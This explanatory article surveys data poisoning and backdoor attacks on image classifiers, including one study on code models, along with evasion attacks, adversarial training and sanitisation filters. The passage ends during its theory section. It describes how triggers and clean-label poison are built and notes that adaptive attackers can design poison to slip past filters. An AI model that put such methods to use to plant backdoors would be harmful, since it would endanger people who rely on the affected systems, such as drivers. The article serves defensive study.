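# Data sanitisation as a complement to adversarial training in security-critical AI systems

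## Poisoning, evasion and the two defences

Data sanitisation and adversarial training protect machine-learning models against different kinds of attack. Data sanitisation, or filtering, is a response to data poisoning, where an attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. The defender finds suspect examples in the training set and removes, relabels or repairs them. Adversarial training is a response to evasion, where an attacker alters an input to the finished model and leaves the training data alone. The defender trains the model on the most damaging small input alterations they can find, so that such alterations no longer change its answers.

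Both attacks matter most in security-critical systems, where someone gains from the model's errors and those errors do serious harm. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave vision for self-driving cars, face recognition and malware detection as examples. Malware is the clearest case, since the author of a malicious program gains whenever a detector lets it through. Even a detector that misses only one program in a thousand, which would be excellent if the misses were random, is close to useless if the attacker can choose which program it misses.

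### A traffic-sign classifier under two attacks

To build a model that recognises traffic signs from a car's camera, developers collect photographs of signs and label each one. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions match the labels. The developers then freeze the parameters and ship the model. An attacker can interfere before or after the parameters are frozen.

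In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) poisoned a network's training data. They started with 8,612 images of US signs in three categories (stop, speed limit, warning). They added a yellow square the size of a Post-it note to some of the stop signs, relabelled those images as speed-limit signs, and trained a network on the mixture. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, close to the 90.0% of a network trained on unaltered data. When a stop sign carried the yellow square, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign 90.3% of the time. This learned rule is called a backdoor, and the yellow square is its trigger. They then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

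In that scenario the attacker was a contractor who ran the whole training process, but less access can be enough. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of poisoning, also describes victims who train their own models on data from outside sources that an attacker may already have tampered with. For vehicles, *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that an attacker could intercept the data while it is being collected.

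*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes an attack on a sign classifier that had already been trained. Its training data had not been tampered with, and it was 91% accurate on its test set. The researchers knew the classifier's parameters and used them to compute a pattern of black and white patches that would pass for graffiti. They optimised the pattern over many views of the sign so that it would work at different distances and angles. When they stuck the printed patches on a real stop sign, the classifier gave their chosen wrong answer on every laboratory image and on 84.8% of video frames from a moving car.

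Both stickers would look like vandalism on the street, but they work for different reasons. The yellow square is an arbitrary mark that has an effect only because the poisoned data linked it to the speed-limit label. The black and white patches exploit a weakness already present in a network trained on clean data. Gu and colleagues compared such weaknesses to bugs, and expected backdoors to remain a threat even if the bugs were fixed, because neural networks are meant to learn to treat inputs with particular properties differently.

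Fooling a classifier is also easier than fooling a car. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried published sign-hiding attacks on four commercial car models. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack and vehicle, 28 had no effect, although one attack could succeed every time against a particular function of a particular car. They suspect this is because the cars store a detected sign until they have passed it, so an attack that hides the sign must work throughout the approach. However, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported consistently misleading a commercial sign reader in real driving conditions.

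### Kinds of poisoning

Cinà and colleagues classify poisoning by the attacker's goal. Indiscriminate poisoning raises the error rate across ordinary inputs. Targeted poisoning makes the model fail on a few chosen inputs, which the attacker does not need to modify at test time. Backdoor poisoning makes the model fail on any input that contains the attacker's trigger.

A defender who watches only ordinary test scores will catch indiscriminate poisoning but miss the other kinds. Khan and Abusaqer (2026) showed this contrast in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, using small models that classify handwritten digits. Randomly mislabelling 20% of the training set cut a logistic regression's accuracy from 90.1% to 83.0%. They also planted a backdoor in 5% of the set by stamping a small white square on images and relabelling them as zeros. Accuracy stayed at 90.1%,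 but the model classified 98.6% of stamped test digits as zeros.

Targeted poisoning can be quieter still. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, took a target image *t* that they wanted misread and a base image *b* from the class they wanted it misread as. They then searched for a poison image *p*:

$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x)-f(t)\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|x-b\|_2^2$$

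Here *f* gives the network's internal description of an image just before its final decision. The first term pulls the poison towards the target in that description, the second keeps it looking like the base to a human, and β sets the balance between them. A reviewer sees an ordinary dog and labels it "dog". Training then bends the decision boundary to put the poison on the dog side, and the nearby target, a fish, ends up on that side too.

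A single poison image was enough for the attack to succeed in all 1,099 trials, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.2% on average. But the conditions favoured the attacker. Only the last layer was retrained, and it had 2,048 adjustable weights for 1,801 training images, so it could fit almost any set of labels. When every layer was retrained, the attack needed about 50 poison images and succeeded at most 60% of the time.

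The dog image is clean-label poisoning, in which the altered examples keep their correct labels. The yellow-square attack is dirty-label, so anyone who looks at the picture can see a stop sign labelled as a speed limit. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) created backdoors without wrong labels. They made correctly labelled images hard to classify by their natural features, so that the model came to rely on the trigger, which was easier to learn.

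Clean-label attacks usually need more poisoned examples than dirty-label ones, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards institute NIST. Even so, *Narcissus* (2022) planted a clean-label backdoor at a poisoning rate of 0.05%, or one in every two thousand training images. Clean-label attacks also suit security data, because anyone can submit a file to a malware-sharing platform, where antivirus tools rather than the submitter supply the label.

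### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average error small. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside that average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The input is *x*, such as a photograph of a sign, and *y* is its label. The model's parameters are θ, and *L* is the loss, which grows as the prediction gets further from the label. The alteration is δ, and 𝒮 is the set of alterations the attacker may use. 𝔼 is the average over examples drawn from the data distribution 𝒟. The attacker solves the inner maximisation by finding the allowed alteration that raises the loss most. The defender solves the outer minimisation by choosing parameters that keep the average loss low even under such alterations.

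For images, 𝒮 usually allows each pixel to change by at most ε, the perturbation budget. This is an ℓ∞ limit, which caps the largest change to any pixel. *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (Chen and Liu, 2022) lists alternatives such as ℓ0, which counts the altered pixels, and ℓ2, the straight-line distance. The choice of limit determines which attacks the defence covers. A sticker changes a few pixels by far more than a small ℓ∞ budget allows, so a sign classifier trained only against faint changes across the whole image has no guarantee against the patches on the stop sign.

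No one can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats this step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓ*L* shows, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss. The function sgn keeps only that direction, and α is the step size. The projection Π moves any pixel outside the allowed range back to the nearest edge of that range.

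Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 and seven steps of size 2 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with pixel values from 0 to 255. A pixel with the value 120 may therefore range from 112 to 128. Suppose the random starting point puts it at 127. If the gradient for that pixel is positive, the step takes it to 129 and the projection returns it to 128. All the pixels are updated this way at once. After seven steps, the training algorithm adjusts θ to reduce the loss on the altered image, still with the label *y*. Each adjustment therefore takes about eight gradient calculations, compared with one in ordinary training. A version with a single large step needs less computation, but in the same experiments networks trained on it at large budgets showed no resistance to PGD.

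Adversarial training also reduced accuracy on unaltered images. In that 2017 work, the adversarially trained network correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, compared with 95.2% for a comparable network with ordinary training. Its accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was 45.8%.

### What each defence leaves open

Filtering relies on poisoned examples differing detectably from clean ones, whether in their labels, their effect on accuracy or the model's internal representation of them. (Data sanitisation can also mean erasing private data from disks and shared files to protect the people the data describe, which is unrelated to poisoning.) A filter can fail by keeping poisoned examples or by discarding clean ones, and a stricter threshold generally reduces the first error but increases the second.

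Even a perfect filter would not prevent evasion. The stop-sign classifier that failed against graffiti-like patches had no poison in its training set. Mądry and colleagues used ordinary training on clean data to build a classifier for handwritten digits, and its accuracy fell from 99.2% to 6.4% when they applied the one-step attack to the test images.

Adversarial training does not check whether the training labels are correct. The maximum is taken over δ alone, so the label *y* stays as the training set gives it. Vassilev and colleagues describe the method as training on adversarial examples "using their correct labels", but nothing in the formula ensures that the labels are correct. If the training set contains a stop sign with a yellow square and the label "speed limit", the inner attack finds the faint alteration that does most to push the network away from this false label, and training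 then teaches the network to keep the label anyway. On that reasoning adversarial training might even entrench a backdoor, and some experiments have found that it can. Clean-label poison has correct labels, but a conspicuous trigger survives every alteration within the budget, so the network can still learn to rely on it. A trigger fainter than the budget is less reliable, because the inner attack may scramble it.

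### Three measures and a four-way comparison

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an evasion attack within the budget. Robust accuracy depends on the strength of the attack used in the test. The CIFAR-10 network above scored 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Any reported robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit that a better attack may lower.

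Attack success rate is the share of test inputs carrying the trigger that the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. Khan and Abusaqer computed it only on images whose true class was not already the target, because if the target is zero, classifying a zero as a zero is not evidence of a backdoor. An unpoisoned model is a useful baseline here too. In Gu and colleagues' tests, the unpoisoned network's accuracy fell to 82.0% on signs with the yellow square, so the sticker alone caused some errors. For targeted poisoning, the natural equivalent is the share of trials in which the attack changes the model's answer for the chosen input.

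To find out whether the two defences complement each other, an experimenter has to train four models on the same poisoned data and attack them all in the same ways. Write *D′* for the training set as collected and *F(D′)* for what the filter leaves of it. One formula then covers all four:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{|F(D')|}\sum_{(x,y)\in F(D')}\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

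Setting ε to zero switches adversarial training off. Letting *F* keep everything switches filtering off.

| Model | Filter | Budget | Weakness to expect from the mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | off | zero | poisoning and evasion |
| Filtering only | on | zero | evasion, and any poison the filter misses |
| Adversarial training only | off | above zero | poisoning, and evasion beyond the budget |
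| Both | on | above zero | missed poison, and evasion beyond the budget |

The last row holds only if the two defences do not interfere with each other, which is far from obvious. Many filters look for poisoned examples using the model's internal representations of its training data, and adversarial training changes those representations. Filters may also remove unusual but legitimate examples that robust training could have used.

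Combining the defences is worthwhile if the attack success rate is about as low as with filtering alone and robust accuracy is about as high as with adversarial training alone, without a large further loss of clean accuracy. An experiment that leaves out one of the models can't establish this. For example, if it compares only "no defence" with "both" and the backdoor disappears, the filter alone may have removed it.

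The choice of attacker matters as much as the choice of models. Chen and Liu note that many defences looked successful until they faced an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of how the defence works. Vassilev and colleagues cite one group that bypassed 13 published defences against evasion in this way. A fair test of the combination therefore needs an attacker who knows about both the sanitisation filter and the adversarial training budget, and who can choose poison that gets past the filter and alterations that fall outside the budget.

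## How data sanitisation finds and removes bad training examples

Most filters compute a number for every training example and remove the examples whose number crosses some threshold before training. They differ mainly in which number they compute. Cinà and colleagues explain that filtering can work because poison has to differ from the other training examples to affect the model. The defender still has to work out where to look for that difference. A yellow square, for example, takes up only a few pixels of a photograph but produces a very strong signal inside a trained network, so one filter can miss poison that another finds easily.

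Filters also differ in what the defender needs beforehand. Some require examples known to be clean, while others require a network trained on the suspect data, so the defender has to train twice. A few score each example by how easily an evasion attack changes the model's answer on it.

### Distance from the class centre and from neighbours

The simplest filter averages all the examples that share a label to get a class centre μ, and then measures how far each example lies from the centre of its own class:

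$$d_i = \|x_i - \mu_{y_i}\|_2$$

The defender removes the examples furthest from their class centre. Cinà and colleagues list this as the "sphere" defence, since everything it keeps lies inside a sphere around that centre. The related "slab" defence measures distance only along the line between two class centres. Neither needs a trained network, but both rely on poisoned examples lying further out than clean ones.

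Poison weakens this filter because the defender computes the centre from data that include it. Suppose a share *q* of a class is poison, and the average poisoned example lies a distance *D* from the average clean one. The centre then moves *qD* towards the poison. At 10% poison, the poison's average is 0.9*D* from the centre and the clean average 0.1*D*. At 30% the distances are 0.7*D* and 0.3*D*, so distance separates the two much less clearly. Trusted clean data would hold the centre in place. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) write in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* that without such data, outlier detection becomes much less effective, and attackers can exploit it to mount stronger attacks once poison reaches 30% of the data.

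For images, distances between raw pixels are also a poor way to tell poisoned examples from clean ones. Two photographs of one stop sign, in sun and in shade, can differ by far more than the same photograph with and without a Post-it. Chen and colleagues separated poisoned from clean images of handwritten digits with 58.6% accuracy when they split the raw images into two groups, and with 99.97% accuracy when they used a trained network's internal values for the same images. Many later filters therefore work on *f(x)*, the network's internal description of an example.

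One of these, Deep k-NN, compares an example with its neighbours instead of its class centre. As Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) describe it in *SAGE*, the method finds the *k* training examples nearest to the example in the space of *f*, and flags the example if its label differs from the most common label among them. This suits the clean-label attack by Shafahi and colleagues, which makes a picture of a dog resemble a particular fish in the network's internal description, so the picture's neighbours there are mostly fish even though it is labelled "dog".

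The number of neighbours, *k*, has to be large. If an attacker plants 500 poisoned dog images around one fish image, the ten nearest neighbours of each poisoned image might all be other poisoned images labelled "dog". Han and colleagues set *k* to the number of examples in a class, which is 5,000 for CIFAR-10. The filter also relies on the surrounding data being labelled correctly, and a straightforward search over 50,000 examples has to compare about 1.25 billion pairs.

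### Reject On Negative Impact

Another approach ignores where an example lies and measures what it does to the model. Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI, came out of work on email spam filters. The defender trains one model on a base set *T* and another on *T* plus the candidate example *z*, and compares their accuracy on a held-out set *V*:

$$\text{impact}(z) = \text{Acc}_V\big(T \cup \{z\}\big) - \text{Acc}_V(T)$$

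If adding *z* lowers accuracy substantially, the defender leaves *z* out. The method needs reasonably clean base and held-out sets, and it assumes that a single poisoned example does measurable harm.

That is plausible for indiscriminate poisoning of a small spam filter, which trains quickly. For a deep network, testing 50,000 examples means 50,000 extra training runs, which at an hour each would take nearly six years on one machine. Chen and colleagues reject methods of this kind for deep networks because they require too much computation. They also object that the defender has no images carrying the trigger, so the held-out set can't reveal a backdoor even with faster computers. Khan and Abusaqer's backdoored digit classifier was exactly as accurate on ordinary digits as the clean one, so RONI would find no negative impact.

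### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, start from the idea that training amplifies a trigger. The trigger predicts the attacker's label all by itself, so the network strengthens any internal feature that responds to it. Poisoned examples therefore drift away from the clean examples that share their label. The algorithm looks for the direction of that drift:

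1. Train a network on the whole suspect training set.
2. Take the *n* examples with one label and record *f(x)* for each, using a late layer of the network.
3. Compute the average of these vectors, subtract it from each of them, and stack the results as the rows of a matrix *M*.
4. Find the top right singular vector *v* of *M*, which is the direction along which the class varies most.
5. Score each example by its squared projection onto *v*.
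6. Remove the examples with the highest scores. The number to remove is 1.5 times the most poison the defender thinks the class could contain.
7. Do the same for every other label, then train a new network from scratch on what remains.

In symbols, steps 3 to 5 are:

$$\bar f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i), \qquad v = \arg\max_{\|u\|=1} \|Mu\|^2, \qquad \tau_i = \big((f(x_i)-\bar f)\cdot v\big)^2$$

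A small calculation shows why this picks out the poison. Suppose clean and poisoned examples each have a variance of 1 in every direction. Poison makes up 10% of the class, and its average lies 10 units from the clean average. The gap between the two groups adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 10² = 9 to the variance along the line joining their averages. The variance is therefore 10 along that line and 1 in every perpendicular direction, so *v* points along the line. The class average lies 1 unit from the clean average and 9 units from the poisoned average, so an example at the clean average scores 1² = 1 and one at the poisoned average scores 9² = 81.

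A share *q* of poison at a distance Δ from the clean data adds *q*(1 − *q*)Δ² to the variance, so poison is harder to detect when it is scarce or close to the clean data. Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate poisoned from clean examples if Δ² is at least 6σ²/*q*, where σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group. This means a gap of about 7.7σ at 10% poison and about 24.5σ at 1%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the filter can also work with smaller gaps.

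They tested the filter on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. They drew a small mark (a single pixel, an X or an L) on images from one class and added them to another class, labelled as that class. Adding marked planes to the birds raised the largest singular value from 1,194 to 1,613, while the second largest rose only from 1,116 to 1,207. In one run with 250 poisoned images in the dog class, the attack success rate was 89.8% before filtering. The filter removed all but seven of the poisoned images, and the success rate after retraining was zero. In the worst case in their main table, the filter missed 57 of 250, but the success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 92% and 93%.

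The defender has to guess how many images are poisoned, and the algorithm as written uses that guess to decide how many images to remove from every class. With a guess of 250, it removes 375 images from each of ten classes, or 3,750 images to find 250 poisoned ones.

Later work still uses the method. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models of program code, where poisoning 1% of the data was enough for attacks to succeed 100% of the time. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses the projection without squaring it and flags examples that score well above the mean. This requires choosing the sign of *v* correctly, because −*v* is an equally valid singular vector and the wrong sign would give the poison the lowest scores.

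### Activation clustering

Activation clustering, which Chen and colleagues published in the same month as spectral signatures, also starts from a network trained on the suspect data and examines one label at a time. It looks for two groups of activations (the values inside the network) instead of one direction. A poisoned network labels an ordinary speed-limit sign by its speed-limit features, but it gives a stop sign with a sticker the same label because of its stop-sign features together with the sticker, so the two signs produce different activations.

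The filter records each example's activations in the last hidden layer and reduces them to ten numbers with independent component analysis. This method expresses data as a few statistically independent parts. The filter then runs *k*-means with *k* = 2. This algorithm places two centres, assigns each example to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes.

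On a traffic-sign dataset with a Post-it-like trigger, the clusters separated poisoned from clean signs without a single error. However, *k*-means returns two clusters even when a class contains no poison, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poison. Chen and colleagues tried several tests for this:

- Relative size: if attackers can poison at most 20% of a class, say, a cluster with less than 20% of the examples is suspect. Clean classes usually split fairly evenly, but some split 70 to 30.
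- Silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. Poisoned classes scored between 0.09 and 0.33 and clean ones between 0.07 and 0.11, so the ranges overlap.
- Reclassification: train a new network without the suspect cluster, then let it classify that cluster. Clean examples mostly get their own label back, while poisoned ones mostly get the label of the class they came from.

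Reclassification was found to be the most reliable method, though each check requires another training run. The silhouette test did badly in later work. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that it missed more than half of the attacks on one widely used type of network, even though the poisoned and clean data formed clearly separate groups.

How well this filter and spectral signatures work also depends on the kind of trigger. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, used each to pick out the most suspicious 1% of CIFAR-10 under six attacks. Both did well against two attacks, including the small-patch attack of Gu and colleagues, and poorly against the other four. Li and colleagues suggest that complex triggers covering the whole image leave a less distinct trace in the network's activations. Attackers who know about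 these filters can also design poison to evade them.

### Isolation by training loss

Li and colleagues proposed Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), which monitors the network as it trains. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with nine different attacks and tracked the training loss. Loss fell much faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones, and for six of the nine attacks it was almost zero after two epochs (passes through the training set). This happens because a trigger that always appears with the same label is easier to learn than the visual features of an object such as a cat.

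Backdoor examples stand out because they are unusually easy to learn. Randomly mislabelled examples are probably harder to learn than most, since nothing in the image supports the wrong label, so a filter that flags low-loss examples would miss them.

Removing the lowest-loss examples early in training sounds like an obvious filter, but Li and colleagues found that it doesn't work. Some poisoned examples keep a high loss, and a few powerful attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images. If the defender waits longer, many clean examples reach a low loss too. ABL therefore changes the training objective so that the gap stays open. If ℓ is the loss on a single example, the network spends its first 20 epochs minimising:

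$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{sign}(\ell-\gamma)\cdot \ell\big], \qquad \gamma = 0.5$$

An example with a loss of 0.7 contributes +0.7, so training lowers its loss as usual, but one with a loss of 0.3 contributes −0.3, so training raises its loss. The loss on clean examples ends up around 0.5. The loss on poisoned examples falls so fast that many still get well below 0.5. After epoch 20, ABL isolates the 1% of examples with the lowest loss.

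It then uses these examples instead of discarding them. For the remaining 80 epochs, the network minimises the loss on the other 99% *minus* the loss on the isolated 1%. This pushes the network to get the isolated examples wrong, which breaks the link between the trigger and the attacker's label. The method works even though most of the poison is still in the 99%, because all of it depends on the same link.

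Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, ABL cut the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 7.7%. On German traffic signs, the average over five attacks fell from 99.4% to 7.3%. The most successful of those five, which blends a second picture faintly into the whole image, still worked 24.6% of the time. On CIFAR-10, ABL held the small-patch attack's success rate to about 5% even when half of the training set was poisoned. When 70% was poisoned, two of the four attacks tested succeeded more than 60% of the time.

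ABL needs neither trusted data nor a second training run, but it always isolates some training examples, even when none are poisoned. On an unpoisoned traffic-sign dataset, it lowered accuracy from 97.9% to 96.4%.

### Filters from 2025 and 2026

Aseervatham, Kerzazi and Bennani (2025), in *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks*, try to recover the trigger itself. They assume that it is the same pattern in the same place on every poisoned image, so its pixels vary much less from one poisoned image to the next than the pixels around it do.

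One way to find poisoned images is to train a network so small that it can learn a simple trigger but not much else. In each class, the 20 images it classifies most confidently are likely to be poisoned. The defender finds the pixel that most affects these predictions and checks whether it matters as much for the images the network is least confident about. If a statistical test finds a clear difference, the defender treats the class as suspect. The candidate trigger consists of the pixels that have a strong effect on the prediction and a low variance. The defender pastes it onto images from other classes and keeps it only if the network then assigns them to the suspect class. Finally, the defender trains a detector on images with and without the pasted pattern, runs it over the training set, and uses the results to train a clean model.

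They measured detection with the F1 score, which is high only when both precision (the share of flagged images that are poison) and recall (the share of the poison that gets flagged) are high. With a patch trigger and a single target class, the average F1 was 99.2%. When every class contained poison, it was 93.6% on CIFAR-10 and 66.5% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. On Tiny ImageNet with every class poisoned and triggers that were 90% transparent, it was zero. Over all 80 experiments, the method averaged 78.7%, compared with 62.5% for ABL. F1 may undervalue ABL, which needs to find only a small, fairly pure sample of the poison.

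All the filters above rely on class labels. Large image models often train on web pictures that no person has labelled, which software selects by comparing them with text or other pictures. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes a detector for such collections that does not use class labels. A pretrained model, ImageBind, turns each picture into a vector, and an ordinary classifier sorts the vectors into normal and poisoned. With a support vector machine as the classifier, training on 100 images was enough to sort the other 900 in the set without error.

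But the "poisoned" pictures in this test were adversarial examples made with PGD, the evasion attack described earlier. Their budget was 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 25 on the 0-to-255 scale, three times the budget Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. The detectors did less well on an attack that searches for the smallest alteration that works. Gupta and Passerone did not train a model on the filtered pictures, so the result is evidence that software can spot altered images, but not that removing them stops a poisoning attack.

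SAGE, the filter that Han and colleagues published in October 2026, compares each training example with a few that an expert has checked. Earlier filters of this type use 100 to 10,000 examples verified as clean. Such sets are expensive to build and hard to keep free of poison. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned examples whose images had been altered but whose labels had not. In the same study, a single poisoned image among 100 supposedly clean ones made one detector perform worse than a random baseline.

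SAGE needs far fewer examples, but some of them must be confirmed poison. For a candidate *i* and a verified set *G*, it computes:

$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_{j\in G} e^{\tau\, \mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)}\, g_j}{\sum_{j\in G} e^{\tau\, \mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)}}$$

Here *z* is an image's feature vector, and sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The value *g* is 1 for verified poison and 0 for verified clean images, and a larger τ gives the most similar images more weight. Suppose τ is 5 and *G* contains one poisoned image at a similarity of 0.9 and one clean image at 0.5. The score is *e*^4.5 / (*e*^4.5 + *e*^2.5), or about 0.88. SAGE removes any image that scores 0.5 or more. The network that produces *z* trains on a different dataset, so the attacker's poison can't influence it.

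In the main tests, the verified set had 20 clean images, two from each CIFAR-10 class, and two poisoned ones. Three clean-label attacks each planted 500 poisoned images meant to make the model misclassify one particular image. For each attack, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 on average and removed between 769 and 995 images in total. The attacks succeeded in 15% to 100% of trials without a defence and in at most 5% with SAGE. SAGE was less effective against clean-label backdoors. It cut the Narcissus attack's success rate from 91% to 13%, but another attack still succeeded 46% of the time.

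Accuracy fell by up to five percentage points, which is surprising for a filter that discards less than 2% of the data. Deep k-NN reduced accuracy by as much in the same tests after removing only about 0.4%, so the removal of images is unlikely to be the main cause.

The larger limitation is that the defender must already have found two of the poisoned examples. This is realistic after an incident, when investigators have traced an attack to particular files, but much less realistic when someone only suspects that a dataset is poisoned.

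### What a filter's errors cost

Suppose 500 of the 50,000 examples in a training set are poisoned, a rate of 1%, and a filter flags 90% of the poisoned examples and 5% of the clean ones.

| | Poisoned | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 500 | 49,500 | 50,000 |
| Removed | 450 | 2,475 | 2,925 |
| Left | 50 | 47,025 | 47,075 |

Poison now makes up about 0.1% of the training set (50 out of 47,075). The filter has also removed more than five clean examples for every poisoned one, because clean examples were 99 times as common before filtering. If the poisoning rate had been 0.1%, the same filter would have removed 45 poisoned examples and about 2,500 clean ones, or about 55 clean examples for every poisoned one.

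Filters differ widely in how much clean data they remove. Against one attack on networks trained from scratch, SAGE removed 897 images, while EPIC, a filter that needs no verified data, removed 20,174, or 40% of the dataset. Only about 60 of the images EPIC removed were poison. The attack succeeded in 5% of trials with either filter.

Whether the 50 remaining examples matter depends on the attack. Narcissus needs one poisoned image in two thousand, which would be 25 in a set of 50,000, so a filter that catches 90% of the poison might not stop it. But some attacks fail while most of the poison remains. In one of Han and colleagues' tests, Deep k-NN found only about 176 of 500 poisoned images, and the attack's success rate still fell from 100% to zero. Retraining the model and attacking it is therefore a better test of a filter than counting the poisoned examples left.

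The clean examples that a filter removes are not a random sample. Suppose that 100 of the 5,000 clean stop signs in a training set are covered in snow, and that the filter wrongly removes 5% of the signs, or 250. If it removed them at random, about five would be snowy. But a filter that measures distance from the class centre removes the most unusual signs first, so the 250 could include all 100 snowy ones. The usual tests would hardly show this, because if the test set has the same share of snowy signs and the model misreads every one, accuracy on stop signs falls by only two percentage points. The harm would fall on people who drive in snow or, in a medical or speech-recognition system, on patients with a rare condition or speakers whose accent is rare in the data.

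Some evidence suggests that filters work on varied classes. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single class of "pets", added marked cars to it, and found that spectral signatures still removed every car. Chen and colleagues poisoned a class of warning signs that ranged from pedestrian crossings to merging lanes, and activation clustering made no errors. They attribute this to the fact that a network doesn't need to learn differences between examples that share a label, so those differences stay small in its activations. But neither experiment tested a small group within a class, since the cats and dogs were two large groups of equal size.

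When Han and colleagues tested SAGE with verified clean images picked at random instead of evenly from every class, the number of clean images wrongly removed rose from about 200 to between 1,500 and 2,200. A filter that compares examples with a verified set can easily mistake an unfamiliar kind of example for a poisoned one, so a group missing from that set is at risk of having its clean examples removed.

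ABL probably makes errors on different examples. It isolates the examples that are easiest to learn, and the clean ones among them tend to be typical examples with many near-duplicates.

Defenders can also have people check the examples the filter flags before deleting them. Chen and colleagues tile the images of a suspect cluster into a mosaic, so anyone can see that a cluster labelled as speed limit signs consists of stop signs with Post-its. This works for dirty-label poison, but the annotators' record on altered images suggests it would do little against clean-label poison.

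### Removing, relabelling or repairing

After a filter flags suspect examples, the defender still has a network trained on them. Li and colleagues compared ways to deal with this on CIFAR-10, with a small-patch trigger on 10% of the images. They used ABL's isolation step to flag 20% of the data because most of the alternatives fail when it flags only 1%.

| Treatment of the flagged images | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
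|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 85.4% |
| Remove, then continue training the same network | 99.1% | 83.6% |
| Remove, then train a new network from scratch | 11.2% | 86.0% |
| Keep, but shuffle their labels | 30.2% | 83.8% |
| Keep, and train the network to get them wrong (ABL) | 3.0% | 86.1% |

Removing the poisoned examples had almost no effect on a network that had already learned the backdoor, because further training on clean images does not correct its response to the trigger. The network also has to be retrained from scratch, which takes a lot of compute for a large model.

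Relabelling can be quicker than retraining from scratch. Chen and colleagues restored the correct labels of poisoned digits and continued training on those images alone. The network converged after 14 epochs, compared with 80 for training from scratch on the full dataset. Errors on a test set of clean and poisoned digits fell from about a third to less than 2%. Correct labels probably worked better than Li and colleagues' shuffled ones because each relabelled image trains the network to ignore the trigger. But the defender has to know the correct label, and relabelling can't fix clean-label poison, whose labels are already correct. ABL doesn't have this limitation. On CIFAR-10, it cut the success rates of two clean-label backdoor attacks from over 99% to below 0.1%.

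These treatments also affect wrongly flagged clean examples differently. Removal only wastes them, but automatic relabelling mislabels them, and ABL's unlearning trains the network to get them wrong. Li and colleagues found that isolating more of the data further reduced the attack success rate but also lowered clean accuracy, and they recommend isolating less than 5%.

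## What theory proves about filtering and robust training

Experiments test a defence only against attacks someone has thought of. A proof can cover every attack of a given kind, but only under assumptions that real systems may not satisfy. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) gives the result most relevant to combining the two defences. It proves that for one kind of backdoor attack, filtering the training data and learning a robust classifier are nearly the same problem.

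The classifier has two classes. The attacker plants a dirty-label backdoor by adding a trigger to examples from one class and giving them the other class's label (the target label). The trigger must leave an example's true class unchanged. The attack succeeds if a model that fits the training data perfectly gives the target label to nearly all triggered inputs.

### Room for a backdoor

Images of handwritten digits are usually black in the corners. A linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, can therefore put any weight on a corner pixel without changing how it labels ordinary digits. Suppose it labels an image "seven" when the total is positive and "one" when it is negative, and that ordinary digits have totals between −5 and 5. If the trigger raises the corner pixel from 0 to 1 and training gives that pixel a weight of 10, every triggered image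 has a total of at least 5 and is labelled "seven".

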